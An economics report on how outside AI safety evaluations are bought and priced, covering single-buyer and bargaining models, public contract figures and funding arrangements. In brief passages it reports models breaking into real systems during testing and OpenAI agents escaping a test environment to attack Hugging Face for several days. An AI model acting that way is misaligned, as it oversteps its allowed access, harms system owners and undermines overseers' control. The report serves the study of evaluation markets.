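# Pricing of third-party AI safety evaluations when there is a single buyer

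## What is bought in an outside safety evaluation, and when is there only one buyer?

In third-party AI safety evaluation, outside organisations, known as evaluators, test an AI company's models and check its safety practices. The companies that train the models, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators range from small non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research to consulting firms and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that in September 2026 executives of six large AI companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

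In an ordinary market, a seller can turn down a low offer and try another customer, so the going price is a rough guide to what the work is worth. Many safety evaluations have only one possible buyer, which makes their price much weaker evidence of their value. That buyer may also be the party being evaluated.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure skill in an area such as hacking or biology, so that the developer knows which protections to add. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or straying from the assigned task.

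The buyer of an evaluation receives a measurement taken under particular conditions, which may not hold under others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from such results beyond the settings of the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on how badly the model might behave. A clean result can therefore come from a safe model or a weak test, and the buyer will often struggle to tell which.

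An audit is a check of a company's safety claims or practices against a standard, using non-public information. METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report is an early example. Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, and METR examined whether the reasoning was sound. METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, based on what they can establish. At the lowest level, where they place METR's review, an auditor typically works for a few weeks and takes much of what the company says on trust. An audit at the highest level, which nobody can yet carry out, could rule out deliberate deception. Higher levels cost more, so a quoted price for an audit is hard to interpret without knowing which level the buyer wanted.

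The two kinds of work also require different people. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, separates generating facts (running the test) from analysing evidence (judging whether the facts together support a claim of safety), and doubts that one organisation should do both. If he is right, each kind of work has fewer potential evaluators than the total number of organisations, because a firm that specialises in breaking into computer systems cannot replace one that reviews safety arguments.

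The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, lists three functions of outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods on the same question, and supplying expertise or extra staff. A developer that needs extra staff is buying labour and may be the only reader of the result, but one that wants confirmation is also buying credibility, which has no value unless outsiders believe the evaluator. One engagement can serve both purposes, which is partly why it is hard to price.

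### What an evaluator needs

People are the scarcest input. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on specialised safety testing of the most advanced models. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Some tests also require expertise outside AI. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires a biologist who knows which steps are difficult.

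Computing power is easier to find because cloud companies rent it out, but repeated runs on a large model are expensive, and most outside evaluators have a fraction of a developer's budget. Evaluators also need test questions, software for running and scoring them, and secure facilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* requires partners, by default, to run cyber evaluations in an isolated environment with no internet access. Anthropic introduced such conditions after models broke into real systems during testing.

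An evaluation also requires access to the model. The most basic form, "black-box" access, lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and "white-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An evaluator may also want a version without safety training, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. An audit also requires company records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get black-box access, and that they rarely have more than a few weeks and sometimes have only days.

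For pricing, the important thing about each input is who controls it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the evaluator holds a resource for the whole funded period or whether a provider can withdraw it at will. It treats a philanthropic grant as controlled by the evaluator, and free credits for using a provider's systems as only partly so. The evaluator has less control over access to an unreleased model than over either of these. It can hire staff and rent computers from many suppliers, but it can get the model and the company's records only from the developer.

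### Monopsony and bilateral monopoly

A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, just as a monopoly is a market with a single seller. The economist Joan Robinson introduced the word in 1933. In a monopsony, the buyer's own demand moves the price. Suppose an agency is the only employer of a certain kind of tester and has hired ten of them at £1,000 a day each. An eleventh will come only for £1,100, and the agency has to pay everyone the same rate. Hiring the eleventh would then cost it £2,100 a day, made up of £1,100 in wages and a £100 rise for each of the other ten. The agency may well stop at ten, even if the eleventh tester's work would be worth £1,500 a day. A monopsonist therefore tends to buy less, and pay less, than competing buyers would.

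A bilateral monopoly is a market with one buyer and one seller. Neither can trade with anyone else, so supply and demand do not determine a single price, and the outcome depends on bargaining.

The market for AI safety evaluation as a whole has a handful of buyers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies subject to the EU's rules for models with "systemic risk" at 5 to 15 worldwide, and some governments also commission or run tests. An evaluator that falls out with one developer can, in principle, work for another. The single-buyer analysis applies to a particular specialism or a particular engagement, such as an evaluation of OpenAI's next model, since only OpenAI can give an evaluator access to it.

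Sellers can be as scarce as buyers. After the security incidents of 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported that one outside partner had built the evaluations behind breaches involving three laboratories, which suggests that very few suppliers do this work. This was not a monopsony, because the supplier evidently had three customers. It was presumably better able to set its price than a non-profit waiting for permission to test one model.

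### Three ways to end up with one buyer

The most common reason for there being only one buyer is that the developer controls access to its own unreleased model. Others may want the test done and have the money for it, yet be unable to commission it. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had its own staff and public funds and had worked with Anthropic before, but it still did not get access. In an arrangement that is unusual by the standards of economics textbooks, the developer is the only possible buyer of the evaluation because only it can supply the access the evaluation requires.

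Releasing a model weakens the developer's control over who can buy an evaluation, since anyone can then pay to query the model. Release does much less to open up audits, because training records and internal versions of the model stay private. A legal duty to hire an auditor, like the one Illinois has enacted from 2028, does not solve this problem by itself, because it requires the developer to buy an audit but doesn't settle whether anyone else can.

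A government agency can also be the only customer when a test is so specialised or secret that nobody else could lawfully or usefully buy it. The obvious candidate is a firm whose cleared staff check whether a model reveals classified weapons information. The evidence here is thinner, and the argument rests more on reasoning than on known contracts. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside testing may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. But this also suggests that developers want such tests, so the agency is the sole buyer only if secrecy, or the lack of any other use for the work, keeps developers from buying them.

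The remaining route to a single buyer is dependence, where several buyers exist but the evaluator draws nearly all its income from one and could not survive losing it. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing usually treats it as a warning sign when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and they concede that evaluators of the most advanced AI may find it hard to stay below that. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven to keep each under 15%, and eleven to keep each under 10%. Since the whole market has 5 to 15 companies, the evaluator would have to work for a large share of the industry at once.

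Some organisations have other income, which can make them less dependent on developers. Buck says that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing for Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence. Not every evaluator can rely on other income. Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, described philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field as it grows.

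### Who selects, who pays, who opens the door, who reads

"The buyer" is a loose phrase because buying an evaluation involves four roles: selecting the evaluator, paying, granting access and using the report. One party often fills several of them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

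Accountants have long kept such roles apart, at least formally. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, describes an assurance engagement as a relationship between the party responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who checks it, and the users who rely on the result. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* adds that the same international standard includes an "engaging party" who commissions the work, which may be a regulator, the company itself or somebody else. In British financial regulation, when the Financial Conduct Authority wants an independent "skilled person" to review a firm, either the regulator or the firm makes the appointment, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the firm pays in both cases. Choosing the reviewer can therefore be separated from paying for the review without a new source of funding.

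For a model that the developer has not yet released, the roles usually fall like this:

| Role | A developer buys | A government buys | A charity funds the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the evaluator | Developer | Agency, which may use its own staff | Charity, or an evaluator that applies to it |
| Pays | Developer | Agency | Charity |
| Grants access | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Uses the report | Developer; the public sees what the contract allows | Agency, and the developer if there are faults to fix | Public and researchers, and the developer |

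The access row is the same in every column, so a change of payer does not automatically produce a second buyer. For example, Anthropic recently chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, working inside the company, and will fund that work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In the pilots Anthropic has discussed with non-profits, the non-profits would use their own money but would still need Anthropic to give them access.

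Granting access also gives the developer a say over the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described an existing contract under which an evaluator may need the developer's consent to publish confidential information. Developers can give up some of this control. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluator, still needs the company's approval to publish its findings.

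## Who pays for outside evaluations today, and how much?

Developers still do most of the testing of their own models. The best count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper maps 519 evaluations from 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about a model and its tests, to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. The remaining 166 or so average a little over two per system card.

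There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones recur across developers. Their funding comes mainly from a small, recurring set of charities, companies and governments, and some evaluators take money from a developer whose models they help to evaluate. Researchers found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce in a field this small, where even funders who picked evaluators at random would often pick the same ones.

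The mapping counts every evaluation equally, whether it took an afternoon or two months, so the 68% figure does not measure the developers' share of spending. It also covers only what developers chose to cite and what evaluators and funders chose to disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment with four developers, would count only if a system card cited it. Concentrated funding does not by itself show that funders influence the findings.

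### Donors, developers and taxpayers

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which monitors compliance with the EU's AI Act, on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*.

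METR accepts free tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models, and describes the amount as significant. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR investigated together with Redwood Research. METR's work used roughly $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI, according to Ottenheimer (2026), *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post that is scathing about METR but takes the figure from METR's own report. METR can therefore correctly report that it takes no money from OpenAI, even though OpenAI bears a large part of the cost of a METR investigation. Such non-cash payment is arguably part of the price.

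Other evaluators sell their work to developers, as Accenture does to Anthropic. In an older case, OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI, a research organisation that sells some of its work, to write 300 questions for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the questions and can see them and their solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch AI holds back. FrontierMath is not a safety test, but a developer could commission one on the same terms. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, so OpenAI was not the only possible buyer, though it may have been the only willing one.

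Taxpayers fund the public institutes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building its own evaluation team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the team as one of the largest in the world. AISI also buys work from outside firms and donates money to METR, another evaluator.

Its American counterpart is CAISSI, part of the US standards agency NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government renamed it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's voluntary agreements with developers and its leading role in unclassified evaluations. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Because that model's weights are public, an agency with staff and computers can evaluate it without the developer's agreement.

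### What governments have paid

Governments publish many of their contracts, which provide the best price data available. AISI's purchases appear on two official British websites, Find a Tender and Contracts Finder.

One of the earliest contracts went to Pattern Labs, an American security firm that also advertised its services to AI labs, according to PublicTechnology. In February 2024, AISI's parent department hired the firm for cyber evaluation and advice at £195,434. Find Tender's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) records that the department received one bid and said that, for technical reasons, only Pattern Labs could supply the service. The department still listed price as its award criterion. Two months later, it moved the end date and raised the value to £293,151, according to Contracts Finder (2024). The increase of exactly 50% suggests that it extended the work at the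 original rate.

A broader AISI contract, for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous behaviour, drew far more interest. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, won in July 2025. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the contract at £5 million, twice the initial estimate. Price made up only 20% of each bidder's score, against 70% for quality, so bidders were under limited pressure to charge less despite the competition.

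In October 2025 AISI also paid SaferAI, a French organisation, to review AISI's own risk assessment methods. There was again a single bid and no competition "for technical reasons", according to Find Tender's *Justification* (2025). Critics object when developers pay their own reviewers in this way.

Where the records give start and end dates, we can estimate a monthly price. Pattern Labs' first contract, after the extension, comes to about £105,000 a month. Its second, for nine months of safeguards research from September 2024, is listed at £459,875 in Contracts Finder (2024), or about £51,000 a month. Without staff numbers, we can't tell whether Pattern Labs halved its rate or sent half as many people. Faculty, a London company, received about £65,000 a month for modelling threats to AI safeguards, based on the figures in BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). RAND Europe's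 contract to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, listed in Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, comes to about £58,000 a month over the six months given in Contracts Finder (2026).

Several other purchases were for single pieces of testing. Find a Tender's *AI Safety Institute* notice covers automated benchmarks for chemistry and biology. AISI also bought biology evaluations in which the model can use tools (Find a Tender) and a test of safeguards (Find a Tender, *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation*). A firm named Smarter Society received £2.3 million to administer an AISI evaluation fund for a little over five months, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Most of that is presumably money to pass on to evaluators. AISI has also planned a standing agreement with many suppliers of AI research, estimated at £19.5 million on Find a Tender.

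American records need more careful reading because the headline figure is often a maximum. In September 2025, NIST ordered a year of work from the contractor Analygence on tasks that test models' hacking ability. HigherGov (2025) lists the order as worth up to $2,095,338, of which NIST had committed $813,700. NIST pays by the hour, so the final price depends on how much work it requests. NIST received two bids for the order.

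The gap is wider for chemical and biological tests. In August 2025 NIST signed agreements with five organisations, including Battelle and Deloitte, under a $3 million ceiling. The agreements run for one year, with four optional years, according to GovContractFinder's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). Signature Science (2025), another of the five, confirms that CAISI will issue individual orders under that ceiling. SecureBio's entry in Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* also lists the $3 million ceiling, but NIST had committed only $331,800 to SecureBio.

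In the list below, a price is the value of a signed contract, a budget is the most the buyer may spend, and an estimate is a forecast made before any contract exists.

| Buyer | Work and supplier | Amount | Kind of figure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber evaluation and advice, Pattern Labs | £293,151 (at first £195,434) | Price | Contracts Finder |
| AISI | Safeguards research, Pattern Labs | £459,875 | Price | Contracts Finder |
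| AISI | Safeguards threat modelling, Faculty | £298,630 | Price | BidStats |
| AISI | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Price | Find a Tender |
| AISI | Biology evaluations with tools | £235,084 | Price | Find a Tender |
| AISI | Safeguards evaluation | £255,600 | Price | Find a Tender |
| AISI | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations, Rethink Priorities | £5,000,000 | Price | Find a Tender |
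| AISI | Review of AISI's own methods, SaferAI | £63,543 | Price | Find a Tender |
| AISI | Infrastructure risk monitoring, RAND Europe | £348,959 | Price | Stotles |
| AISI | Administration of an evaluation fund, Smarter Society | £2,300,000 | Price | Contracts Finder |
| AISI | Planned agreement with many suppliers | £19,500,000 | Estimate | Find a Tender |
| NIST | Cyber evaluation tasks, Analygence | $2,095,338 ($813,700 committed) | Budget | HigherGov |
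| NIST | Chemical and biological evaluations, five suppliers | $3,000,000 ($331,800 committed to SecureBio) | Budget | GovContractFinder |

The European AI Office went to market on a larger scale, with a single tender in six lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* announced a total of €9,080,000, which the Office divided as follows:

| Lot | Subject | Amount | Kind of figure |
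|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1,800,000 | Budget |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2,000,000 | Budget |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1,800,000 | Budget |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1,200,000 | Budget |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1,200,000 | Budget |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1,080,000 | Budget |

The total later rose to an estimated €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of the contract notice from July 2025. At least one lot's budget must therefore have changed before bidding closed.

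None of these amounts is the price of an evaluation. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks contractors in the first five lots to hold workshops on how harm might occur, build private tests for the Commission, write a standard procedure for using them, and brief officials on new developments. Running complex evaluations is an extra service, provided on demand.

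FAR.AI, a research non-profit, leads the group that won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists two partners and three subcontractors for three years of work. If the six organisations shared €1.8 million evenly, each would get €100,000 a year.

Some of the same suppliers serve several governments. SecureBio (2026), one of FAR.AI's two partners, calls the European work its second major government contract for such evaluations, after CAISI's. The other partner, SaferAI, had reviewed AISI's methods a few months earlier. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The sociotechnical work, at least, brought in a different supplier, the policy consultancy Technopolis Group.

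### What an evaluation costs to produce

Salaries are probably the largest cost for an evaluator that competes with developers for staff. METR promises job applicants base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that it could raise the money it needed but was short of people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, puts METR's staff at 35 and its top advertised salary at $503,000. Within about a month, METR was advertising for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583, as Ottenheimer noted.

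Four researchers at $400,000 a year each cost about $185,000 for six weeks, before computing, management or rent. Government contracts seem to be priced for much cheaper labour. HigherGov estimates that the Analygence order supports 13 full-time staff. Even if NIST spends up to the ceiling, that is about $161,000 per person for the year to cover both pay and overheads. The work may call for less senior people, but an evaluator with METR's pay scale could hardly take such a contract without donors to cover the difference.

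Computing costs are rising as tests get longer. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that larger tests were making accurate benchmarks of hacking skill prohibitively expensive to build. Evaluators often share one connection to a model with other testers, with a cap on how fast they can use it, and some are getting less time with the model than before. Free credits are then worth less, because an evaluator may not be able to spend them before the model is released. The sums can still be large. According to Ottenheimer, someone with a stolen METR access key used roughly $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anybody noticed.

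Some tests also need inputs that evaluators have to buy. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator and one of the subcontractors on the first European lot. He told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which the model must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy details of such flaws, known as zero-days, in a market where it would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

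Ten zero-days would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million, which is more than AISI paid for most of the contracts above. A zero-day also stops being useful for this purpose once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. One developer told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but presumably the model might attack systems whose owners never agreed to a test.

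### The prices that stay private

Most prices between a developer and an evaluator are secret. METR takes no fees from developers, but its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) still sorts information about lab relationships and funding into six levels of confidentiality. Epoch AI is more open than most. In *Support us*, it commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements, and says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its partners. Outsiders would need to know what those consultants charge to work out this minimum.

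Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether developers pay more or less than governments for similar work. Public contracts are a poor guide to developers' fees because many cover designing tests or advising officials, and few cover what developers most often buy, a short test of an unreleased model before a fixed launch date. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an evaluator accepts a lower fee in return for better access, or whether its fee changes after an unwelcome report.

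Secrecy also hides how much an evaluator depends on one client. Applying the auditors' 10% or 15% limit to an evaluator requires knowing its total income and each client's share. For SecureBio, the public record contains $331,800 from NIST and an unknown part of a €1.8 million European budget. SecureBio also works with Anthropic, but there is no public information on whether Anthropic pays it in money or credits, or at all.

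## How is the price set when one buyer faces few sellers?

Most fees are secret, so economic theory is the main guide to how developers and evaluators set them. Monopsony theory most clearly explains why a single buyer commissions too few evaluations, but bargaining theory more closely describes how a developer and an evaluator agree on a fee.

### One buyer and many evaluators

In a hypothetical market, all evaluations are alike and every evaluator receives the same price. To get q evaluations a year, buyers have to offer 100 + 20q thousand dollars for each. One evaluation costs $120,000, and twelve cost $340,000 each. The numbers here and in the examples that follow are illustrative and do not come from real contracts.

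The price rises with the quantity of evaluations because supplying more of them requires attracting more evaluators. In *Monopsonistic Exploitation of Labour* (1969), Robinson explains that an employer may have to attract workers from better-paid occupations, cover moving costs for workers from more distant regions, or overcome a preference for other work. Competition from better-paid occupations is a particular problem in recruiting AI evaluators, since the developers whose models they test want to hire the same people.

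Each further evaluation is also worth less to buyers than the one before, because they commission the most important tests first. Suppose the qth evaluation is worth 580 − 20q thousand dollars, so the first is worth $560,000 and the twelfth $340,000. If many buyers compete, none buys enough to affect the price, and each keeps buying until another evaluation would be worth less than it costs. They stop where 100 + 20q = 580 − 20q, which gives 12 evaluations at $340,000 each.

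A single buyer must account for its own effect on the price, like the agency that could hire an eleventh tester only by giving the other ten a raise. Its marginal outlay is what one more unit adds to its bill, and McGraw Hill's *Monopsony*, a supplement to an economics textbook, finds this by differentiating the total outlay. Here the total outlay for q evaluations, in thousands of dollars, is q(100 + 20q), or 100q + 20q², so the marginal outlay is 100 + 40q. The buyer stops where 100 + 40q = 580 − 20q, so it buys 8 evaluations at $260,000 each.

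A ninth evaluation would be worth $400,000 to the buyer, and an evaluator would do it for $280,000. But paying that price for all nine would add $440,000 to the buyer's bill.

| | Competing buyers | Single buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 12 | 8 |
| Price of each | $340,000 | $260,000 |
| Total spending | $4.08 million | $2.08 million |
| Value of the last evaluation to the buyer | $340,000 | $420,000 |

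Compared with the competitive result, the buying side is $520,000 better off and the evaluators together are $760,000 worse off. The $240,000 difference is the gain lost on evaluations that no longer happen. If the single buyer had paid less for the same 12 evaluations, its gain would have equaled the evaluators' loss.

How much reason a single buyer has to buy less depends on how fast the price rises as it buys more. Robinson (1969), in *Monopsony*, points out that if the supply price is constant, even a very large buyer keeps buying until the value of the last unit equals the price. A single buyer would therefore have little reason to limit its purchases of work that any competent software firm could do, but much more reason to limit its purchases of tests that need one of a few dozen suitable biologists.

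### One developer and one evaluator

Most real contracts do not fit this model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential, ad hoc contracts negotiated one to one. When fees are secret, a developer can offer a ninth evaluator more without raising the pay of the other eight. If it could pay each evaluator the lowest price that evaluator would accept, it would buy all 12 evaluations, at an average of $230,000. Secret negotiation may therefore reduce the buyer's incentive to commission too few evaluations, while leaving evaluators worse paid. The monopsony calculation is better suited to a public agency that pays every supplier a standard rate.

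Sometimes there is also only one plausible evaluator, as in the British contracts that drew a single bid. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) treats a single seller facing a single buyer as one case of a general problem. He starts from what each side would have without a deal, and assumes that neither will settle for an outcome when another would be better for both. He also assumes that ruling out options the parties would not have chosen does not change the result, and that two people in identical positions do equally well. Only the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains meets these conditions. When the parties can pay each other in money, each usually makes the same profit.

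Developers and evaluators are seldom so evenly matched. Later economists allowed for unequal bargaining power, which gives the price

p = m + b(M − m)

The price is m + b(M − m), where m is the evaluator's minimum, M is the most the buyer would pay, and b is the evaluator's bargaining share, between 0 and 1. If m is $300,000, M is $900,000 and b is 0.25, the price is $450,000. The evaluator gets $150,000 more than its minimum, and the buyer pays $450,000 less than its maximum. Under Nash's equal split, b would be 0.5 and the price would be $600,000.

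The formula comes from maximising (p − m)^b × (M − p)^(1 − b), which is Nash's product with each gain weighted by bargaining power. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives b/(p − m) = (1 − b)/(M − p), which rearranges to the formula above.

The evaluator's minimum price covers its costs plus what it would have earned from other work in the same weeks. The buyer's maximum, M, is how much more the evaluation is worth to the buyer than the buyer's best alternative. If an outside evaluation would be worth $2 million to a developer, but its own staff could provide $1.1 million of that value at no extra cost, then M is $900,000, which a price based on cost alone would not take into account.

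The bargaining share is harder to pin down. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models people who make alternating offers and might settle either because they dislike waiting or because they fear the talks will break down. In each case the result approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. In general, the side that minds waiting less does better. An approaching launch date can therefore help an evaluator if the developer would delay the launch rather than go ahead without an evaluation.

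*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) finds that the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share, because a tough stance increases the chance of getting nothing. This probably reduces the share of a small evaluator with salaries to pay and one large contract in prospect. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers take part voluntarily and have substantial leverage over contract terms. That is a reason to set b below one half, but nobody outside these negotiations has the data to estimate b, so 0.25 is only an assumption.

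Nash also assumed that each party knows the other's preferences, but an evaluator usually has to guess M, the most the developer would pay. If the evaluator insists on $700,000 when the developer would pay at most $600,000, the talks may fail even though the evaluator would have accepted $300,000. Bargaining can therefore also lead to too few evaluations, though for a different reason than in the monopsony example.

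A developer often hires several evaluators and negotiates with each of them. Economists commonly analyse such cases with "Nash-in-Nash" bargaining, which applies Nash's solution to each negotiation while treating the other deals as given. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses it for negotiations between an AI provider and the firms it supplies. For evaluations, the method implies that M depends on whom the developer has already hired, since a second team of hackers is worth less if the first has found most of the weaknesses.

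### What grants and legal duties do to the price

A charitable grant can raise an evaluator's price by funding other work it could do instead. Suppose a donor funds research of the evaluator's own choosing, so that taking the developer's job now means giving up work worth an extra $100,000 to the evaluator. The lowest price the evaluator will accept rises to $400,000, and the price the developer pays rises by $75,000 to $525,000, even though the evaluation is worth no more to the developer.

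The grant's effect on the price depends on its conditions. If the donor instead gives $100,000 that the evaluator can spend only on this evaluation, the minimum the evaluator will accept from the developer falls to $200,000, and the price falls to $375,000. The developer saves $75,000, so three-quarters of the donor's money in effect goes to the developer.

Anything that makes an evaluator more eager to do the job lowers the price in the same way. Staff may accept less because they think the work will make AI safer. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators choose engagements partly for what they expect to learn, which is another reason to accept a lower fee. An evaluator may also fear losing access to the next model if it refuses, or hope that charging less for the first job will lead to more work.

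A legal duty to hire an evaluator raises the buyer's maximum, M. If the developer cannot lawfully release its model without an outside evaluation, M might rise from $900,000 to $1.5 million. The price then rises to $600,000, because the evaluator gets a quarter of the increase in M. A duty can also lead to evaluations that would not otherwise happen. Without one, a developer that values an evaluation at only $200,000 will not hire an evaluator whose minimum is $300,000.

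This assumes that only one evaluator can satisfy the law. If an equally acceptable rival would do the work for $500,000, the developer has no reason to pay anyone more. M is then $500,000 and the price is $350,000, which is less than the evaluator received when there was no legal duty and no rival. A legal duty to hire an evaluator raises fees substantially only if few evaluators qualify.

The table gives these cases in thousands of dollars, with b at 0.25 throughout.

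| Case | Evaluator's minimum (m) | Buyer's maximum (M) | Price (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 900 | 450 |
| Grant for the evaluator's own research | 400 | 900 | 525 |
| Grant for this evaluation only | 200 | 900 | 375 |
| Legal duty, no rival | 300 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Legal duty, rival available at 500 | 300 | 500 | 350 |

### Rigour and the public's benefit

So far we have treated an evaluation as a fixed product. In practice, the evaluator decides how hard to look for problems, and the buyer may not be able to tell how hard it looked.

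Private prisons present a similar difficulty. American governments' contracts with prison companies cover matters such as food, hygiene and health care, but *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) argues that they leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards at low wages without breaking its contract. An evaluation contract can likewise specify the number of test runs and the date of the report, but it can hardly specify how inventive the testers will be in trying to draw out a dangerous ability.

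The bargaining formula shows how this hurts careful evaluators. Suppose a less careful evaluator could do the job at a cost of $150,000, and the developer either cannot see the difference or does not mind it. The price falls from $450,000 to $337,500, which saves the developer $112,500. The less careful evaluator makes a profit of $187,500, and the careful one loses work that would have earned it a profit of $150,000.

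Many evaluators are non-profits, so they have no shareholders to benefit from cutting corners. Hart doubts that using non-profits fully solves the problem in prisons, because a non-profit can still turn its savings into higher salaries. The same could happen in AI evaluation, though people who joined the field out of concern about AI may be less tempted than the average prison contractor.

The developer's valuation also leaves out most of the public's benefit. A developer may pay to avoid lawsuits, embarrassment or a failed product, but if an evaluation prevents a catastrophe, most of the people it protects are not parties to the contract. Customers are unlikely to make up the difference, because a company that pays extra for a safer model receives only a tiny part of any reduction in worldwide risk. Brundage and colleagues give such unpriced harms as one reason market pressure may fall short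 and governments might require audits.

In the monopsony example, suppose that each evaluation is worth a further $120,000 to the public. In thousands of dollars, the combined value of the qth evaluation is then 700 − 20q. The best number of evaluations is 15, where the combined value equals the supply price of 100 + 20q. Competing buyers still commission 12, and a single buyer commissions 8, seven fewer than the best number. Four of those seven are missing because there is a single buyer, and the other three would be missing even if buyers competed.

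Liability may prevent some of the evaluations the public needs most. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators, who have far less capital than developers, could face liability out of proportion to their fees and might reasonably decline to evaluate the riskiest systems. A 1% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit adds $200,000 to an evaluator's minimum price, and more if the evaluator is risk-averse. An evaluator that would otherwise accept $300,000 would then need at least $500,000.

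### Hold-up

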